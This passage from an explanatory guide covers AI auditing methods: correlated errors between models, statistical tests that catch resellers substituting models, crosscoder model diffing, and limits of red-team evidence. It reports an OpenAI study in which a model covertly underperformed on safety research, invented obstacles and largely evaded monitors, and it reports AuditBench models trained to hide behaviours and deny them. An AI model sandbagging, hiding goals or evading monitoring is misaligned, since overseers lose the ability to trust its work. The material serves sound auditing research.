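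Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of false claims. The better model accepts another 4.5% that the other rejects, so comparing the two exposes 90% of the better model's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the share that both accept rises by 0.3 × 0.300 × 0.218, or about 2.0 percentage points, where 0.300 and 0.218 are the standard deviations of the two models' errors. Both then accept about 2.5% of false claims, and the comparison exposes only about half of the better model's errors.

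| Correlation of errors | False claims both accept | Better model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | 0% |

The correlation can't exceed about 0.69 in this example, because the better model makes too few errors to match all of the other model's. An auditor might read 0.69 as a moderate correlation, but at that value, comparing the two models exposes none of the better model's errors.

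The result also depends on which model is under audit. If the audited system is the one that accepts 10% of false claims, comparing the two models still exposes about 75% of its errors at a correlation of 0.3. A more accurate reference model therefore helps the auditor even if its errors are just as correlated with the system's.

### How often language models share errors

When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, so an auditor needs to know how often they choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another set, where most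 questions had ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Two models can easily share more errors than random choice would produce, because question writers often include a wrong option that looks right. But tempting options don't explain why some pairs of models shared more errors than others. Models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Faulty answer keys may account for part of this, because when the key is wrong, two good models that give the right answer are counted as sharing an error.

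Models from different companies can also lack independence. When Google's text-unicorn model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

Evidence from programming complicates the finding about accuracy. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and found that the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. However, Kim and colleagues looked at which wrong answer the models gave, while Nogueira and colleagues looked at whether programs failed the same tests. An auditor shouldn't assume that a stronger reference model is either more or less independent.

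Models from 2026 still make correlated errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 recent models and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.46 on a mix of standard tests and 0.38 on a harder one. If two models with correlations in this range had error rates of 10% and 5% on true-or-false claims, comparing their answers would expose only 30% to 40% of the better model's errors.

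Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

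Nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 provide about as much information as 2.2 independent models. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, although nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. Human annotators also disagreed about many of the sentences, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings.

Average correlations can also hide problems that every model gets wrong. Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17. That is more than twice the number predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. But the models may have given different wrong answers, in which case comparing their answers would still flag those problems.

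Asking one model the same question repeatedly is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the answers were the same, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

### A reference from another model family

An auditor might hope to avoid shared errors by choosing a reference model from a different family (a series of related models, such as Llama or Gemma). Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families on five datasets of true and false claims. They used each model's own answers and also trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

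With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Two of the families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Without those two models, false agreement on the second kind of probe was the same across families as within them.

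The benefit was so small because about half of false agreement came from the formula's first term, which depends only on the models' accuracy. A modest fall in correlation therefore removed little of the total, and a less accurate reference model can easily cancel the gain. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an auditor will learn much more by testing particular pairs than by relying on model family names.

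Using probes instead of the models' answers reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of this improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, because their errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors.

### Contradictions that reveal shared errors

Measuring false agreement normally requires an answer key, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove a minimum without one. It relies on the same pairs of opposite claims that catch a single model contradicting itself, such as the pair about 61 and 72. If two models both accept both claims in a pair, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor:

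consistency floor = pairs where both models accept both claims ÷ all pairs

Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one false one, and both models accept the false claim in ten pairs. False agreement is then 10%. In six of those ten pairs, both models also accept the true claim. An auditor can count these six without knowing which claims are true, because both models accept both claims. The count gives a floor of 6% for false agreement.

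The floor misses the other four pairs because at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which the researchers call a flip. Two models that both flip a pair look the same as two models that are right. A developer that trains its model to avoid contradictions may therefore lower the floor without making the model more accurate.

In the models' own answers, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. But the models answered yes too often, which produced many contradictions. After the researchers corrected for this, the range was 30% to 78%. The guarantee also fails if a faulty pair contains two true claims.

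The method works better for language models than for risk scores. A credit model that outputs only a probability of default can't also give a contradictory probability of repayment, so there are no contradictions from which to calculate the floor.

### Different data and methods

An auditor can make shared errors less likely by building the reference model from different data and with different methods, but small changes do little. When Nogueira and colleagues had groups of five programs vote, groups from a mix of language models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have produced, compared with 24% for groups from a single model. Varying the programming language helped a little, and varying the instructions hardly helped.

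Mixing models also has limited value for numerical estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 fairly small models to estimate quantities that nobody could look up directly. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. Averaging the estimates of five similarly accurate models reduced error by 6.6% compared with averaging several estimates from each model alone, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

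All these studies compared existing language models, which learn from much of the same public text. An auditor of a lending system may be able to get data that differ far more, such as another lender's repayment records. The audited lender has no repayment data on the applicants it refused, but the other lender may have lent to similar people. How much this reduces shared errors would depend on how similar the two lenders' customers and policies were.

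### Measuring the correlation

The auditor can measure how far two models' errors overlap by running both on a sample of cases with known answers. Suppose the sample contains 1,000 false claims. The audited system accepts 50, the reference model accepts 100, and 25 of these are the same claims. If their errors were independent, they would share only about five. Comparing their answers would therefore expose half of the audited system's errors, if the sample resembles the cases in the audit. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of models this way when one model judges another.

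Measuring the correlation shows how much reassurance agreement can give and can help the auditor choose between possible reference models, but it doesn't remove any shared errors. A sample is much less useful for very rare failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software.

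The format of a test can distort the correlation too. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that some apparent structure in models' errors came from preferences for particular answer letters, mostly in one small model. An auditor can reduce this problem by rotating the options and giving credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly in every order.

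Predictions about the future need a different measure. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1). But if two credit models each give a borrower a 10% risk of default and the borrower defaults, both have an error of −0.9, even if 10% was a reasonable estimate. Chance in the outcomes therefore makes the errors look correlated. An auditor of risk scores should instead look for groups of people whose average risk both models misjudge.

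### Checks that don't use another model

Real outcomes, rules about how outputs should change, and human judgement can all reveal errors that two models share. People make mistakes too, but their mistakes overlap less. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. In Spiro's study, a crowd of human forecasters was also much more accurate than any of the three models, but the forecasters were unusually skilled and the models were older, such as GPT-4o.

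An auditor can't check every case on which two models agree, so they have to choose which ones to check. Gorbett and colleagues used probes to rank the claims that both models accepted by how close either probe was to rejecting them. Among the 10% closest to rejection, 23% were false, compared with 10% of accepted claims overall. This ranking requires access to both models' internal activity, and it will miss errors that both models make confidently.

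An auditor should therefore also check a random sample of the cases on which the models agree. The auditor can use the share of errors in that sample to estimate how many errors the comparison missed.

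## How is a language model checked against a reference?

An auditor checks a language model against a reference by collecting many answers from both and comparing how often each kind of answer appears. One answer from each isn't enough, because a language model picks each token at random, according to a list of probabilities. A chatbot asked twice to continue the same paragraph will usually write two different continuations, so a difference between two texts may be due to chance.

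An auditor of a credit model can train a second model on repayment records for comparison, but hardly any auditor can afford to build a large language model. Auditors of language models usually use a trusted copy of the same model, an earlier version of it, or a panel of other models as the reference. They can use a trusted copy to check whether a service runs the model it advertises, and an earlier version or a panel to find what is new or unusual about the model under audit.

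### Services that may run a different model

Many people use language models through companies that resell access, and the buyer can't see which model writes the answers. A seller can save money by running a smaller model, or by running the advertised one with less precise numbers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They then examined three of them closely, testing 24 combinations of service and model. In 11 of the 24, the answers to questions written to identify the model did not match the advertised one.

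On MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, Google's official version of Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of the questions correctly, while the three resold versions answered about 37% correctly. Zhang and colleagues say that lower accuracy shows the resold service behaves differently, but that an unreliable service could also score lower without swapping the model. They suspect substitution only when the answers match those of another known model, and even then they don't treat the match as proof.

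On safety tests, the resold versions' harmfulness scores ranged from below the official version's to nearly twice as high. An auditor who tested a model through such a service could pass or fail it based on answers from a different model.

### Model equality testing

A statistical test can check whether two systems draw their answers from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, start with a set of prompts, such as 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia. The auditor submits each prompt ten times to the service and ten times to a trusted copy, using the same settings, and so collects 250 answers from each. A program takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. It then averages these counts and calculates:

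distance = similarity within the reference's answers + similarity within the service's answers − 2 × similarity between the two

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 8 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If the service runs the same model, an answer from one will also match an answer from the other in about 8 positions on average, so the distance is about 8 + 8 − 2 × 8 = 0. If answers from the two sources match in only 5 positions on average, the distance is 8 + 8 − 2 × 5 = 6.

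Chance alone can produce a small distance. To allow for this, the program mixes the two sets of answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the distance. It repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of these shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the systems differ.

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, which is the chance that it flags a service that differs from the reference. They tried it on models with less precise numbers and models with a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written, and found a median power of 77.4% with ten answers per prompt. The test always detected a swap to a completely different model, except between some closely related models in Meta's Llama family, where power fell to about 75%.

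In the summer of 2024 the researchers applied the test to 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. Meta publishes the models' weights, so the researchers could run trusted copies. They used both a full-precision copy and a common half-precision one, and failed a service only if it differed from both. Eleven services failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. For one small Llama model, the answers from Perplexity's version differed from the trusted copy's about as much as answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

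A failed test doesn't show that the service is worse. Across pairs of services, the distance explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their coding accuracy differed. In one pair, both versions were almost always wrong, but the distance between them was large because they were wrong in different ways.

One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed the test. The researchers disclosed this connection and stated that they had told no provider about the work before publishing it. They also released their code, so anyone can rerun the test, although not on the services as they were in 2024.

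The reference can also be the service's own earlier answers, which lets an auditor check whether the model has changed since the audit began.

### Ranking one answer among many

If an auditor sends the same prompt ten times, a dishonest provider could easily notice and route those requests to the right model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* by sending each prompt to the service only once. The auditor collects 100 answers to the same prompt from the trusted copy and finds where the service's answer ranks among them.

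To rank answers, the program needs a score for each. At every position in an answer, the trusted copy can list the possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the program looks up the place of the token that the answer used. The score is the average logarithm of these places, so an answer made of likely tokens gets a low score. The rank is:

rank = (reference answers with a lower score + U × reference answers with the same score) ÷ all reference answers

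U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. For example, ten reference answers might score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.6 and 1.9. If the service's answer scores 1.4, eight of the ten are lower and none is equal, so its rank is 0.8.

A single rank of 0.8 proves nothing, since about a fifth of the trusted copy's own answers would rank at least that high. Over many prompts, however, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the service runs the same model. A different model will tend to use tokens that the trusted copy rates as unlikely, which pushes the ranks towards 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven the spread is:

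statistic = 1 ÷ (12n) + Σ ((2i − 1) ÷ (2n) − rᵢ)²

The term rᵢ is the i-th lowest of the n ranks, and (2i − 1) ÷ (2n) is where it would fall if the ranks were spread perfectly evenly. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a statistic of 0.02, while ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 give 0.62. Chance would produce a value above about 0.46 only one time in 20.

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with the equality test, giving each test 100 requests to the service. They simulated services that diverted from none to all of their requests to a less precise version of the model, and averaged each test's power over that range. The best possible score is about 1, and a test that flags services at random 5% of the time scores 0.05.

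| Less precise version | Rank test | Equality test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Both tests were nearly useless on the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma. This matters little if the 8-bit versions write the same text as the originals, but the answers in this experiment had at most 30 tokens, and a difference might appear only in longer ones. The rank test did much better, scoring 0.86 or above, when the simulated service secretly added an instruction telling the model to ignore its safety training.

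The equality test also raised a false alarm on a real service. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, returned answers without the usual space at the start. This moved every character by one position, so the answers seemed to differ almost everywhere, and the test flagged the service every time. After the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the service 21% of the time.

### When a service diverts only some requests

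A provider can make substitution much harder to detect by answering most requests with the advertised model and diverting the rest to another model. If it diverts requests at random, the expected distance in the equality test shrinks with the square of the diverted share. In the earlier example, replacing the model completely gave a distance of 6. Diverting half of the requests would give 1.5, and a tenth would give 0.06, which is hard to distinguish from the random variation between answers.

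In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that with 200 requests, neither the equality test nor the rank test had any power to detect a provider diverting 10% of them to a substitute. The comparison put the older tests at a disadvantage, because the researchers, who work for TokenRhythm Technologies, set the thresholds high enough to tolerate honest differences between providers and gave the equality test two answers per prompt instead of the ten its inventors used. In a separate check with ten answers per prompt, the equality test still missed both of the substitutes they tried, even when a quarter of the requests went to a substitute.

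### Honest differences between providers

Two honest providers can serve the same model with different settings. One may choose a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The other may penalise repeated words or place a standing instruction before the user's request. These choices change the model's output, so an auditor who compares every provider with a single trusted copy will accuse some honest ones.

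The test that Mei and colleagues published in October 2026 relies on the fact that a change of setting affects all of a provider's answers, while partial substitution affects only a few. It uses the trusted copy to score each answer:

z = Σ (surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ √(Σ variance of surprisal)

A token's surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability that the trusted copy gives to that token, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. Calculating z requires adding up the surprisals, their expected values and their variances over the answer's tokens. If these sums are 32, 20 and 9, then z = (32 − 20) ÷ √9 = 4.

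Next, the program searches for the temperature at which the scores of all 200 answers add up to roughly zero. This cancels a shift that affects every answer. Answers written by another model will often still stand out, so the program counts the answers with z above 3. To set a threshold for this count, the auditor generates answers from the trusted copy under 16 to 19 honest settings and simulates audits of each. The threshold is high enough that no honest setting exceeds it in more than about 5% of simulated audits. In the main experiments, it was between five and eight answers out of 200.

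The false-alarm rate was never above 6.9% on 26 real services with no sign of unusual settings. To measure the test's power, the researchers mixed real answers from substitute models with answers from the trusted copy. The table shows how often the test caught a provider that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B, an open Chinese model, but diverted some requests to a substitute.

| Substitute | Length of answers | 5% diverted | 10% diverted | 25% diverted |
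|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Long | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Short | 29% | 83% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Long | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Previous Qwen release, outside provider | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Previous Qwen release, outside provider | Long | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous Qwen release, developer's platform | Short | 11% | 42% | 78% |
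| Previous Qwen release, developer's platform | Long | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones up to 400. The test was good at detecting another company's model and fairly good at detecting a smaller model from the same family. It almost never detected the previous release when the answers were long and came from the developer's own platform, even after the number of requests was doubled to 400. A provider could therefore pass the test while using last year's version for a quarter of its customers' requests.

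The verdict also depends on which settings the auditor accepts as honest. When the researchers left word-repetition penalties off their list of accepted settings, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own service rose to 27% on short answers. One provider openly adds its own instruction to every request, and even with the full list, the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

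Both this test and the rank test require the model's weights, so they can't be used on closed models such as Claude. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only text from the developer's official service as its reference. The researchers ask a reseller five simple questions 50 times each, such as to pick one item from a list of numbers or colours. Models tend to pick different items when they choose "at random", so the researchers compare the reseller's choices with 1,000 stored answers to each question from the official service.

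For example, the official service might pick 7 in 600 of its 1,000 answers and the reseller in only 15 of 50. A chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if both had the same habits, gives about 17.7. Chance would produce so large a value less than once in 10,000 times. The researchers then combine the p-values of the five questions, where a p-value is the probability of seeing so large a difference by chance:

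T = average of tan(π × (0.5 − p))

combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T) ÷ π

With this method, a very low p-value on one question can determine the result. If four questions have p-values of 0.5 and the fifth has 0.001, T is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005.

The test distinguished all 16 models in the study from one another. Even for the hardest of the 240 pairings, the average combined p-value was about 0.005. The researchers estimated the cost of an audit for four of the models, and each came to less than five cents. The same counts can help identify the substitute if the auditor has stored answers from it. In simulations with ten answers per question, the method identified the right model 99.9% of the time. It could also estimate the share of diverted requests, with a typical error of about six percentage points when half were diverted and each question had 50 answers.

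But the test can flag a service for legitimate changes to a model's instructions or settings. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only these. When they told DeepSeek's Flash model to answer in lower case or in a particular data format, the test flagged it at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more stable and passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes. A flag shows that two services behave differently, but the auditor still has to find out whether a different model is the reason. A reseller could also learn to recognise the five fixed questions.

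### Putting differences into words

An auditor who compares a new version of a model with an old one wants to know how they differ. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for these differences. The program sorts prompts into groups by topic and has both models answer all of them. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a short description of how the two models differ.

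A fluent description may still be wrong, so the program tests it on prompts that weren't used to write it. The program gives a second language model the description and one new answer, without identifying which model wrote the answer. The second model scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model as opposed to the other. If the description is accurate, the two models' answers should receive different scores. The researchers measure this with the AUC, the chance that the scores put a random pair of answers, one from each model, in the right order. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. The program keeps a description only if its scores pass a significance test, corrected for the number of descriptions tested.

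Pope and colleagues first tried the method on differences they had introduced themselves. They took a Gemini model and instructed a second copy of it to adopt one of 36 personas, repeating this four times for each persona. In every run, at least one description identified the persona, even though the prompts were about other subjects. These were easy cases, because an explicit instruction changes a model's answers a great deal.

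In the experiment, nearly all the prompt groups produced a description that passed the test, but on average only 65% produced one that named the planted persona. The descriptions that missed the persona usually described a related trait, and their average AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that named it. An auditor should therefore treat a validated description as a reliable way to tell two models apart, and test separately whether it names the cause.

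The researchers then compared three models with a modified version of each. One version had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Another had ten facts edited directly in its weights. The third had gone through "unlearning", training meant to remove its knowledge of Harry Potter. The table shows the number of descriptions that passed, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Persona prompts (135 groups) | Sentence completions (50 groups) | Questions about misconceptions (15 groups) |
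|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model began to mention Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in answers about entertainers. One of the edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania. The model also became more likely to justify harm or deception. A standard test that checks only whether a model answers yes or no showed almost no change.

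The unlearning results depended heavily on the prompts. An auditor who used only the persona prompts would have reported no side effects. On the sentence completions, the altered model more often left blanks or got facts wrong, but the effect was mild, with no AUC above 0.644. The zero in the table is also some evidence that the program doesn't invent differences. An auditor can check this more directly by running the program on two sets of answers from the same model, where every description that passes is a false finding.

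The method compares typical answers, so it may miss a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 requests.

### Comparing internal features

An auditor with white-box access can look for differences inside the models, including some that no prompt has yet revealed. A language model represents each token of text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A crosscoder is a small network trained to reconstruct the activations of two models from one shared list of features, using only a few features at a time. One feature might be active on recipes and another on requests for song lyrics. A language model can label a feature from the texts that activate it most.

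Each feature adds one set of numbers to the rebuilt activations of model A and another set to those of model B. The auditor compares the sizes of the two:

share of model A = size in A ÷ (size in A + size in B)

A feature with a size of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B has a share of 0.9, and a feature that both models use equally has a share of 0.5. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared features, because a feature that helps rebuild both models reduces the total error more than one that helps rebuild only one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) therefore reserves part of the list for features that only one model may use.

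Researchers compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. One of Qwen's own features was tied to the Chinese Communist Party's positions. They tested its effect by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, but it produced propaganda when they strengthened the feature and answered more truthfully when they weakened it. Llama had a feature that made it assert American superiority. Steering with either feature had almost no effect in the other model.

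A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, unexpectedly revealed a feature in GPT-OSS that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. When the researchers strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the copyrighted work. None of the four models came from Anthropic, where Bricken works and Jiralerspong was a fellow, so this was an outside test that published weights made possible.

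Most of the features that the method assigned to a single model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. On artificial data, where the researchers knew which 102 of 2,048 concepts belonged to only one model, they found more of those concepts by reserving features, but usually got more false alarms too. Results also varied when they retrained the crosscoder from a different random start. The feature for Communist Party positions appeared in all three runs with the same settings, but the one for American superiority appeared in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screening, followed by steering and other tests. They prefer false alarms to missed features, which is reasonable if someone has time to check every alarm.

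A feature that Qwen has and Llama lacks may be common in other models. To find out, an auditor needs more than one model for comparison. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, build one list of features from a panel of four models. When a new model arrives, they leave this "atlas" unchanged and calculate how each of its features would have to combine to rebuild the new model's activations. They then learn a second list of features from the part that the atlas fails to rebuild:

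remainder = new model's activations − activations rebuilt from the atlas

To test the method, the researchers planted three odd objectives in a Mistral model and a Qwen model that the atlas had not included. One objective was to promote a fictional dessert brand, and another was to advocate for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The feature that matched the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, and suppressing the planted mechanism ended the behaviour completely. On Mistral, neither an ordinary crosscoder nor a feature list trained on that model alone ranked the objective first.

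They also examined Qwen2.5 as its developer released it. The atlas failed to reconstruct 73% of the variation in Qwen's activations, compared with 31% to 41% for the four panel models. The unreconstructed part contained features for political arguments, such as suspending the media during unrest or putting public order before individual rights. Steering these features changed how Qwen wrote about politics but did not affect its responses to 100 unrelated prompts.

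Wu and Che stress that this finding is relative to their panel. The panel's models came from Meta, Mistral, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, so a trait shared by Chinese models could look peculiar to Qwen. The atlas also missed about a third of the variation in its own panel members. Some of the remainder may therefore be ordinary material that the atlas learned badly, so an auditor should check whether a suspicious feature also appears in the panel members' remainders.

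### How well auditing tools find planted behaviours

Planted behaviours let researchers check whether an auditing tool's findings are correct, but three eccentric objectives are a small test. *AuditBench*, released in February 2026, is much larger, with 56 language models. Researchers trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to admit it when asked. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools, and the researchers recorded how often it identified the behaviour.

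The agent did best with tools that needed only black-box access, particularly those in which another language model wrote varied prompts for the model being investigated. Tools that read a model's internals helped in some cases. Several tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them alone but didn't improve the agent's results, so an investigator may not use a tool well even if it has been demonstrated successfully.

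The agent's success also varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It found the behaviour more easily in models trained on invented documents than in models trained on example conversations. Stronger training against confessing made the behaviour even harder to find. A tool's success rate on one set of planted behaviours is therefore a poor guide to its success on another, and no benchmark can measure its success on behaviours that arose by accident.

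### The same work with a different stated purpose

An auditor who already suspects a particular difference can use a simpler design, with matched inputs and an earlier model as the control. OpenAI did this in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026. Staff had noticed its GPT-6 Astra model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles during safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, describing the work either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the first description and about 16% under the second, and its output did not mention that it was doing worse work.

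The design is similar to the mystery shopping of Upstart, but it varies the purpose of the work instead of the applicant's college. It also adds a check that the mystery shopping lacked by testing an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tasks described as safety research had simply been harder, Sol should have done worse on them too, but it showed essentially no gap between those tasks and the others. This makes a flaw in the tasks a less likely explanation, provided that Sol completed enough of them for a gap to be visible.

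OpenAI found that the drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and the company says openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Its monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour.

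OpenAI ran this study, chose the tasks and graded the results. The findings are unflattering to OpenAI, so it is less likely to have exaggerated them, but outsiders can't tell what it tested but didn't report. An outside auditor could repeat the main comparison with black-box access to both models, as long as OpenAI keeps the older one available. Tracing the gap through training requires saved copies of the model from each stage, which only OpenAI has.

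## How many tests support a conclusion?

A single verified failure is enough to prove that a system can fail. To estimate how often it fails, an auditor needs a random sample of cases from real use, and the sample must be larger if failures are rare. For example, DeepXplore darkened a road image and a network steered towards the guardrail. This showed that the network could make the mistake, but not how often it would on real roads.

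### Why a search doesn't give a rate

Adversarial testing favors cases that are likely to fail. Suppose a bank's system wrongly refuses 20% of self-employed applicants with no credit history and 1% of everyone else. The first group makes up 1% of all applicants. An auditor who suspects a problem submits 900 applications from that group and 100 from everyone else, and finds 181 wrong refusals. The error rate in the tests is 18%, although the system wrongly refuses only about 1.2% of its real applicants.

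This auditor can correct the figure by weighting each group's failure rate by its share of real applicants. The corrected figure is still uncertain, because the rate for the other 99% of applicants comes from one failure in 100 tests. If a program or a language model chose the cases, nobody knows how strongly it favoured each kind, so the auditor has no weights to apply. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes red teaming (adversarial testing for harmful behaviour), which finds failures but doesn't measure how common they are, from audits that estimate a defined quantity.

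Measures of bias have the same problem. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) warns that an audit can overestimate or underestimate a disparity if its queries don't represent the people the system serves. It proposes pooling results from several auditors who each have access to a different part of the population.

### When every test is clean

If a system fails at rate p, the chance that n random tests all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound is the rate at which a clean run would be only 5% likely:

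(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system passes all 300 tests, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that it fails at most 1% of the time. An auditor needs fewer tests to support a higher limit or to have less confidence in it. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests programs that control simulated robots, needs about 45 runs without a failure to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%. Each failure increases the number of tests needed. To support the 1% limit at 95% confidence, an auditor needs 473 tests if one fails and 628 if two fail.

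The bound is little help with rare, severe failures. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 answers and answers a million requests a day gives dangerous advice ten times a day. A run of 300 tests would miss the problem 99.7% of the time, and the auditor would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to rule out a rate that high.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no harmful answers should change an auditor's mind. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts or 0.5%. If 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, produce no harmful answers, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and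 the lower rate is half that, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful answer shift the odds by less than a factor of two.

Kaur also argues that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single failure. At the 1% rate it is 1.4 times as strong, but both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would typically fail about five times in 520 prompts. A single failure in 520 prompts favours the higher rate only if that rate is below about 0.27%.

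Skilled red teaming can provide more evidence per attempt than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, that one result multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. A red team that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence, however high its success rate. An auditor would have to test the red team on models already known to be safe or unsafe to learn those two rates.

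### What counts as a test

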